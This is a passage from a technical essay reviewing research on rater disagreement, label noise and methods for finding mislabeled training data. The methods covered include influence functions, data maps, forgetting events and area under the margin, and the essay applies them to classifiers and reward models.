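4. Draw about ten labels per item from the corrected shares, and score the model against each of them.

The flip rate is lower than the rate of self-contradiction. A rater who flips 10% of the time contradicts themselves when exactly one of two answers is a flip, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. With two possible labels, the correction is:

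stable share = (observed share − flip rate) / (1 − 2 × flip rate)

If 70% of labels are "harmful" and the flip rate is 10%, the stable share is 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. To check this, suppose 75% of raters consider the item harmful. Nine-tenths of them label it "harmful", which gives 67.5% of all labels, and a tenth of the other raters do so by mistake, which adds 2.5%. The total is the observed 70%.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a public dataset of comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, which contained 100,696 repeated labels. Few raters had labeled the same comment often enough to have their own flip rate, so the researchers pooled comments with similar levels of disagreement. Where raters were split about 60–40, they contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 17.6%. Correcting for those flips changes the split to roughly 65–35.

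They then rescored a model that detects toxic comments. Its ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, fell from 0.973 to 0.726 (0.5 is no better than guessing). Recall, the share of toxic comments it caught, fell from 83% to 50%.

This fall in scores comes from judging the model against individual raters instead of the majority. Even an ideal model that always predicted the majority label would score only 0.70, because no filter can satisfy people who want opposite things. Removing the raters' slips from the test would raise that score to 0.73. On a task with less room for opinion, choosing the intended meaning of a word, the ideal model's accuracy was still 99.7%.

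Weng calls the corrected labels a "noise-free test set", which overstates what the correction achieves. Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 2,662 cases in which a rater had labelled the same comment at least three times, so the rater's usual answer was known. The correction moved measured accuracy only 27% of the way towards its value on those usual answers, and ROC AUC 36% of the way. It can also erase a minority view. If 8% of raters call a comment harmful and the flip rate is 10%, the formula reduces their share to zero, even if all of them would give the same answer every time.

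### Predicting each rater separately

Majority labels can be inconsistent even when each rater is consistent. In the Gab Hate Corpus, 18 raters labelled 27,665 posts from the social network Gab for hate speech, with about three raters per post. Two posts containing the same insult can get opposite majority labels because different raters saw them. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran tried to avoid this by training models to predict each rater's label and then taking a majority vote of the predictions. They compared four set-ups, all built on BERT, a language model from 2018, using F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful. The majority label determines which posts count as hateful here.

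| Set-up | What it learns | F1 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The majority label | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | A separate model for each rater | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | All raters' labels, from one shared output layer | 56.9 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | All raters' labels, with a separate output layer for each rater | 59.5 | 22.3 |

The ensemble did worst, probably because each of its models learned only from the posts one rater had labelled. In the multi-task model, all 18 raters' labels train the shared layers, and separate output layers capture how each rater differs.

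The raters' predicted votes tend to disagree when the model's final label is wrong, which is more useful than the modest two-point gain at predicting the majority. The variance of these votes, which can be at most 0.25, averaged 0.049 when the label was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. A company could send the posts with the most divided predictions to a human moderator.

Weng reports only the Gab results. Davani and colleagues also tried the multi-task model on Reddit posts that 82 raters had labelled for six emotions, and it beat the baseline on only two. When they kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, it beat the baseline on four, but the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. The method therefore seems to need many labels from each rater. One alternative is to group raters who tend to agree and model each group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this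 beat both majority voting and modelling each rater individually, and took less computation to train than the latter.

### Choosing whose judgment counts

Once a model can predict each rater's judgment, someone has to decide which predictions count. Suppose group A makes up 80% of the rater pool and 30% of its members call a comment harmful, while group B makes up 20% and 90% of its members do. Across the whole pool, 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 42% call it harmful, so under majority rule the comment stays up. On a jury with equal numbers from each group, the figure is 60% and the comment comes down, even though no rater has changed their mind. On a jury of 12, giving group B five seats is enough for an expected majority of 6.6 votes for "harmful".

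In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues built a system that lets its user make this choice openly. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each labelled by five people from a pool of 17,280 who had also stated their race, gender, politics and other characteristics. Like a film recommender, it predicts a person's reaction from the item, the groups that person belongs to and their own past ratings. The user chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. For each new comment, the system draws 100 juries that fit the description and predicts the score from 0 to 4 that each juror would give, without showing any of them the comment. It then averages the scores within each jury and returns the median of the 100 averages.

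A standard model that makes one prediction for everybody differed from individual raters' scores by an average of 0.90 points, compared with 0.61 for jury learning. The improvement was largest for Black raters, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. In a separate study, 16 online moderators designed juries with 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors in the original dataset. These juries changed an average of 13.6% of verdicts, which shows that the choice of jury matters but not that the new verdicts were better.

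One objection is that choosing the jury is a political act, and whoever does it can often determine the verdict. The system includes a tool that finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. It is meant to show users how much a verdict depends on who votes. Gordon and colleagues reply that ordinary training also uses a jury, but an implicit one that nobody deliberately chose. In their dataset, it was 74% white. They want organisations to publish their juries so that people can challenge them. They concede that a user who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and that companies might use a jury to evade blame for their decisions. Their argument about ordinary training is a good answer to anyone who thinks majority voting is neutral, but it does not settle who should choose the jury.

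Demographic categories also predict an individual's views poorly, and the paper's results support this. A version of the model given raters' groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Gordon and colleagues reply that this is why they model individuals, and why the interface shows how much the members of a group differ. Modeling individuals makes each juror's predicted vote more accurate, but the user still fills seats by category. A seat reserved for a conservative woman goes to one drawn at random, whose views may not be the ones the user had in mind.

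### Unstable preferences and discarded ones

Preserving disagreement makes sense only if raters hold views that last longer than the labelling session. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that they always do. They cite sixty years of research in which people answered survey questions on which they had no opinion, or formed a preference on the spot from the wording. To look for this behaviour in AI data, they compared each rater's answers with that rater's other answers in two datasets: PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which they score prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

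Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in the PRISM dataset in which someone had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The researchers also classified 44 inconsistencies in which the exchange was exactly the same. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. Because they selected these 44 for being inconsistent, the proportions don't show how common either cause is in preference data generally.

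The PluriHarms analysis covers 100 raters but only seven pairs of prompts. On the three pairs the researchers judged to mean the same thing, 71% of ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Such lapses can affect the final labels. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. A rater who scores everything at 100 is perfectly consistent and has the highest possible average, so some of the link between consistency and severity may come from the arithmetic alone. If so, removing inconsistent raters would also remove lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues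 leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) have the opposite worry, that pooling labels throws away good answers. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies to 107 prompts on locally contested subjects. Each prompt had three replies, which three people marked as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, a majority approved at least two replies, but a system that keeps only the most popular reply would discard the rest. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

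The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies they saw, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved replies. The figure shows that people often find several replies acceptable, but not that their differences follow cultural lines. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that, because some appeal to coherent local or practical considerations. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so it is unknown how much of this variety RLHF would lose.

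The two studies are compatible. Chua and colleagues did not test whether participants would accept the same replies on another day, while Ghafouri and colleagues mostly compared people with themselves, so their results are weak evidence about disagreement between people with stable views. Most ratings of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms were reasonably close, so it would be a mistake to dismiss disagreement as noise, though a single score is not enough to model someone's values. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, which would give developers a rough idea of which preferences last and provide the data needed for disagreement deconvolution.

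Repeating questions will not catch every problem. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can answer consistently while judging different things. To discover that, a developer would have to ask them what they thought the word meant.

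## Finding wrong labels after collection

Even a well-run project ends up with some wrong labels, and checking every item again would take about as much work as labelling it the first time. The second half of Weng's essay is about using a model to narrow the search. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of bird photos, and a rater has labelled one of them "dog". During training, the other bird photos push the model towards predicting "bird" for this one, while its own label pushes towards "dog". The model can fit the wrong label only by memorising that photo, which usually takes longer than learning a general pattern, and a developer can measure this difference.

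Weng covers ways to find and exclude mislabeled examples, not ways to train a model that tolerates them. All the methods look for labels that conflict with the rest of the data, so they can miss errors that raters share. If every rater mistook coded threats for jokes and labeled them "harmless", those labels would agree with one another, and the model would learn them as easily as correct ones.

### Influence functions

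The most direct way to test an example is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. For 10,000 examples, that would take 10,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to neural networks. Their formula for the influence of a training example z on a test example is:

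influence(z, test) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's prediction is. The gradient, ∇L(z), gives the rate at which the loss on z changes as each of the model's parameters changes. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves, and so how quickly it rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H gives an estimated movement of the parameters, which is larger in directions where the average loss curves less. Multiplying that movement by the test example's gradient gives the estimated change in the test example's loss.

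Influence is the rate at which the test loss changes as the training example z gains weight. Removing z from the n training examples lowers its weight by 1/n, so the estimated change in test loss is −influence/n.

To find wrong labels, Koh and Liang use the same example as both z and the test example. This estimates how much worse the model would be at predicting an example's label if it had never trained on that example. For example, nine of ten nearly identical comments might be labelled 0 for harmless and one labelled 1 for harmful. The model has one parameter, the number it predicts for all ten. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets the prediction to the average, 0.1, and H is 1. The gradient is the prediction minus the label, which is −0.9 for the odd comment and 0.1 for each of the others. The odd comment's influence on itself is therefore −0.81, compared with −0.01 for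 the others. By the formula, removing the odd comment would raise its loss by 0.081. Retraining without it would raise the loss by 0.095, so the estimate is a little low, but it correctly identifies the odd comment.

Koh and Liang tested this on 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam, after flipping a random 10% of the labels. They simulated a person checking the emails in order of influence and correcting any flipped labels. This method found the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first, and much faster than checking at random.

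An influential example may still have a correct label. In another test, Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children from a dataset of diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital. Three of the remaining four children had been readmitted, so the model wrongly classified many other children. For one of those errors, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Their labels were correct, but the training data included too few children.

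The main obstacle is the size of H, which has one row and one column for every parameter. With a million parameters, it has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out in full, but their approximation is still slow for a large language model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a different approximation called EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). It treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices, then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices have two million entries in total instead of a trillion.

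EK-FAC let Grosse and colleagues study models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million for the largest studied before. They wanted to explain how language models generalise, so their work is evidence that the calculation is feasible at that size, but not that it finds wrong labels.

### Data maps

Recording the model's predictions during training takes less computation. Models usually go through their training data several times, in passes called epochs. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability that a model gave to each example's recorded label after every epoch. They call the mean of these probabilities confidence and their standard deviation variability. A data map plots every example by these two numbers.

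| Probability of the recorded label, epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Region of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.04 | Easy to learn |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.28 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |

The third example is the most suspect, because the model consistently gave its label a low probability. In one such case from WinoGrande, a dataset of sentences with a missing name, Amy's handwriting is neat and Cynthia's is sloppy because ___ was careless. The recorded answer is Amy, but it should be Cynthia.

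To test the idea, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels and retrained the model. The flipped examples moved to much lower confidence and slightly higher variability. A simple classifier that used only confidence then separated flipped from untouched examples perfectly. Weng writes that she is unsure why the classifier didn't use variability too. A footnote in the paper largely explains the choice. Variability alone gave an F1 of only 70%, while confidence alone gave 100%, so adding variability couldn't have improved the score on that test.

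But the test was easy. The researchers flipped only labels that the model had found easy to learn, to avoid accidentally correcting existing errors. When they ran the classifier on the original datasets, it flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 of the 550,000 in SNLI, in which raters judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the recorded labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. The figures for SNLI were 76% and 4%. (The paper describes sampling 50 flagged examples from each dataset, which is hard to square with WinoGrande having only 31.)

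These figures also imply that the classifier missed many mislabelled or ambiguous examples. If 13% of WinoGrande's unflagged examples are mislabelled or ambiguous, it missed more than 5,000 and found about 21. In SNLI, it found roughly a third. The samples were small, so these are rough estimates, but a perfect score on artificial errors is clearly a poor guide to how many real ones a detector will catch.

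### Forgetting events

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a model went from classifying an example correctly to misclassifying it. If the model's successive predictions for a photo are wrong, right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the photo has two forgetting events. An example is unforgettable if the model learns it and never gets it wrong again. Examples that the model never learns count as forgotten infinitely often.

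The researchers randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. The most forgotten photos had changed labels, and no photo with a changed label was unforgettable.

Unforgettable examples can be removed safely, as Weng says, but a few lines earlier she mistakenly calls the forgettable ones "redundant". About 31% of the original CIFAR-10 photos were unforgettable in all five training runs, and Toneva and colleagues could remove the 30% that the model forgot least without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Removing the same number at random lowered accuracy quickly. Removing groups of photos that the model forgot more often generally hurt accuracy more, except for the most forgotten group, some of which seemed to do harm, perhaps because they were mislabelled.

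Weng defines unforgettable examples as those whose predicted class stays the same throughout training. Taken literally, that would include a mislabelled bird that the model always classifies as a bird. Someone looking for errors would then assume that one of the clearest cases needs no checking.

### Area under the margin and noisy cross-validation

A count of forgetting events ignores how wrong each prediction was. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the model's raw scores for each class. The margin is the score of the recorded label minus the highest score among the other labels. If a bird labelled "dog" scores 2 for dog and 5 for bird, its margin is −3. The area under the margin (AUM) is the average margin over the epochs. If the bird's margins over four epochs are −3, −4, −2 and 1, its AUM is −2. The last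 margin is positive because the model has memorised the wrong label, but the negative average still indicates the error.

Zero is not a reliable cut-off. In one test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, up to 40% of correctly labelled photos had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues therefore estimate the cut-off from examples whose labels they know to be wrong:

1. With 10,000 items and 9 classes, pick 10,000 / (9 + 1) = 1,000 items at random and move them to a fake tenth class.
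2. Train the model. The fake class has nothing in common except its label, so the model can learn it only by memorising.
3. Find the AUM that 99% of these 1,000 threshold samples fall below.
4. Flag every other item whose AUM is no higher than that.
5. Repeat with a different 1,000 items, so that the first 1,000 also get checked.

A fake class is better than a random real one because a real one might correct an existing error by chance. Training also stops about halfway, before the model has memorised much, so the two runs together take about as long as ordinary training.

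Noisy cross-validation, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids memorisation more directly. It splits the data in half at random, trains a model on one half, and accepts a label in the other half only if it matches the model's prediction. It then swaps the halves and does the same again. The iterative version repeats the process with a growing set of trusted examples. However, the method rejects correct labels whenever the model's prediction is wrong. If the model is right about 90% of correctly labelled items, the method rejects the other 10%.

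Pleiss and colleagues compared these methods by giving some photos random labels, discarding the photos each method flagged, and training a model on the rest. The table shows the percentage of test photos the final model got wrong.

| | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-100, 20% noise | CIFAR-100, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 25.0 | 43.3 | 50.4 | 62.5 |
| Iterative noisy cross-validation | 10.5 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 44.6 |
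| AUM | 9.8 | 12.5 | 34.5 | 38.7 |
| Perfect removal of the random labels | 9.0 | 9.7 | 35.5 | 39.0 |

On CIFAR-100, using AUM worked slightly better than removing exactly the labels that the researchers had corrupted, perhaps because AUM also removed errors already in the dataset. Using it to remove 13% of the original CIFAR-100 lowered classification error by 1.2 percentage points. But AUM and its competitors had the most trouble identifying wrong labels on the harder datasets when few labels were wrong, which is probably closer to what a developer with reasonably careful raters would face.

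### Why flagged labels need review

When wrong labels are rare, even a good detector produces many false alarms. Suppose 5% of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the wrong ones but flags 5% of the correct ones. It flags 400 of the 500 wrong labels and 475 of the 9,500 correct ones, so only 46% of the 875 flagged labels are wrong. If 1% of all the labels were wrong, that share would fall to 14%.

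The detector is still useful because a reviewer will find 400 errors among the 875 flagged items, compared with about 44 in a random sample of the same size, and can correct the labels instead of losing the items. Deleting all 875 would lower the error rate from 5% to 1.1%, but would also throw away 475 good examples. Those examples would tend to be unusual or difficult, because detectors tend to flag such items. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that low confidence often went with disagreement between human raters, so some of the deleted labels could also be legitimate minority opinions.

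Hard examples can be especially valuable when a model has to handle unfamiliar material. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained models on either all or a third of a question-answering dataset, then tested them on questions with distracting sentences added. Accuracy was 81.7% with all the data and 78.3% with a random third. It was 83.3% with the hard-to-learn third, where wrong labels are most common, and 83.9% with the most ambiguous third. Deleting every hard example could make a model worse at these questions.

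Easy examples also matter. A model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones was enough for it to learn.

### Language models trained for a few epochs

Most of these tests used classifiers and artificial errors. Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, and the ranking of photos by forgetting events was stable only after about 75. Developers often fine-tune language models for just a few epochs. With one epoch, the model trains on each example only once, so it can't get an example right and later get it wrong, and the variability of a single prediction is zero.

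Data maps are easier to adapt. Swayamdipta and colleagues used only five or six epochs. They suggest that developers could instead record predictions every few training steps, which might be more efficient, provided they ignore the first few steps, before training has stabilised. Noisy cross-validation needs no training history, because it relies on predictions for examples the model has not seen. For a reward model, confidence is the average probability it gives to the reply the rater picked, and the margin is the difference between the two replies' scores. Threshold samples can't be used directly, because a choice between two replies doesn't allow for a fake third class.

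The kind of labeling error matters more than the number of epochs. Randomly flipped labels are hard for a model to learn because they follow no pattern. But if raters consistently prefer longer replies, a reward model can learn that preference and become confident in the labels that reflect it.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this by training a reward model for four epochs, starting from the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama-3-8B. They took 15,000 preference labels from Anthropic's public dataset and flipped 6.56% of them to favour longer replies. In a second version, they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic replies, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They then estimated how each label affected the model's loss on a small, carefully chosen validation set in which the better replies were concise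 or free of sycophancy. They treated labels that increased this loss as suspect.

This method ranked a flipped label as more suspect than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length bias and 71% for sycophancy. Alternatives, including the reward model's own confidence in each label, scored about 60%, where random guessing would give 50%. The validation set probably explains much of the difference, since it gives the method a standard independent of the biased labels. As few as 50 validation examples were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With a validation set from a different dataset, the figure for length bias fell to 62%.

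Min and colleagues also had people review the 100 most suspect labels in the original data, without any artificial flips. The reviewers judged 47 to be wrong, 38 to be correct and 15 to be ties. In a random 100, they judged 13 to be wrong. The method therefore found wrong labels at almost four times the random rate, but deleting all 100 flagged labels would have removed more correct or tied labels than wrong ones.

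### Guiding non-expert raters

Influence estimates could also show raters how their judgments differ from an expert's. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who labels 432 pairs of replies, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Both judge replies by correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Bob gives these qualities the wrong weights. They used influence functions to find which of Bob's labels helped or hurt the reward model's predictions of Alice's choices, then had an algorithm adjust his weights accordingly. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2%.

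Alice and Bob are simulated raters. The simulation assumes that they would score every reply identically on each quality and differ only in how much weight they give each one. It also assumes that Bob can adopt new numerical weights exactly. The simulation did not test whether a person would learn anything from seeing a list of their most harmful labels, though the list could be useful in a calibration session.

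### Conflicting results on large models

Other researchers have found influence estimates much less reliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two models with seven billion parameters on a mixture of harmless examples and 20 harmful ones. They then checked whether influence functions would trace the models' harmful replies to the harmful examples. When half the data was harmful, three influence methods picked a harmful example as the most influential at least 82% of the time. When only 8% was harmful, they did so 0.1% to 7.3% of the time on Llama 2 and 10% to 21% of the time on Mistral. In one case, a method traced instructions for insider trading to an example about recycling paper.

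A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the two texts, succeeded at least 96% of the time in every mixture. This test partly favours the simpler method, because Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential examples would be of the same kind as the reply. But they also retrained models on the examples each method selected, and the simpler method's selection worked better on two of three tasks.

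They offer three explanations. The usual approximations may reduce the inverse Hessian to little more than a constant, so the part of the formula that takes the most computation has almost no effect. Fine-tuning may also stop before the model has converged, although the formula assumes convergence. Finally, changes in parameters poorly predict changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 0.24% to about 91%, while fine-tuning on harmless ones left it at 0.48%, yet the parameters changed by the same amount in both cases.

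The results depend partly on which layers of the model go into the calculation. Using all of them takes a lot of computation, and a 2022 paper had recommended using the first, which represents individual words. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (November 2025), Vitel and Chhabra tested that recommendation by adding wrong labels to eight language datasets, removing the 30% of examples that looked least helpful, and retraining. On Mistral 7B, early and middle attention layers usually worked best, beating the worst choice, generally the final classification layer, by 10–15%. Choosing which examples to remove by a vote across layers often worked better than averaging the layers' scores. But on Llama-3.2 1B, a smaller model, no influence method with averaged scores beat removing examples at random.

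Min and colleagues got their positive results with a faster version of DataInf, one of the methods that failed in Li and colleagues' tests. One likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues traced one reply at a time, whereas Min and colleagues measured each label's effect on a whole validation set, which averages out some of the error. Neither group tested EK-FAC. A developer can test whether a method works on a particular dataset with fairly little work by repeating Min and colleagues' check, in which people judge a mix of 100 flagged labels and 100 random ones without knowing which are which.
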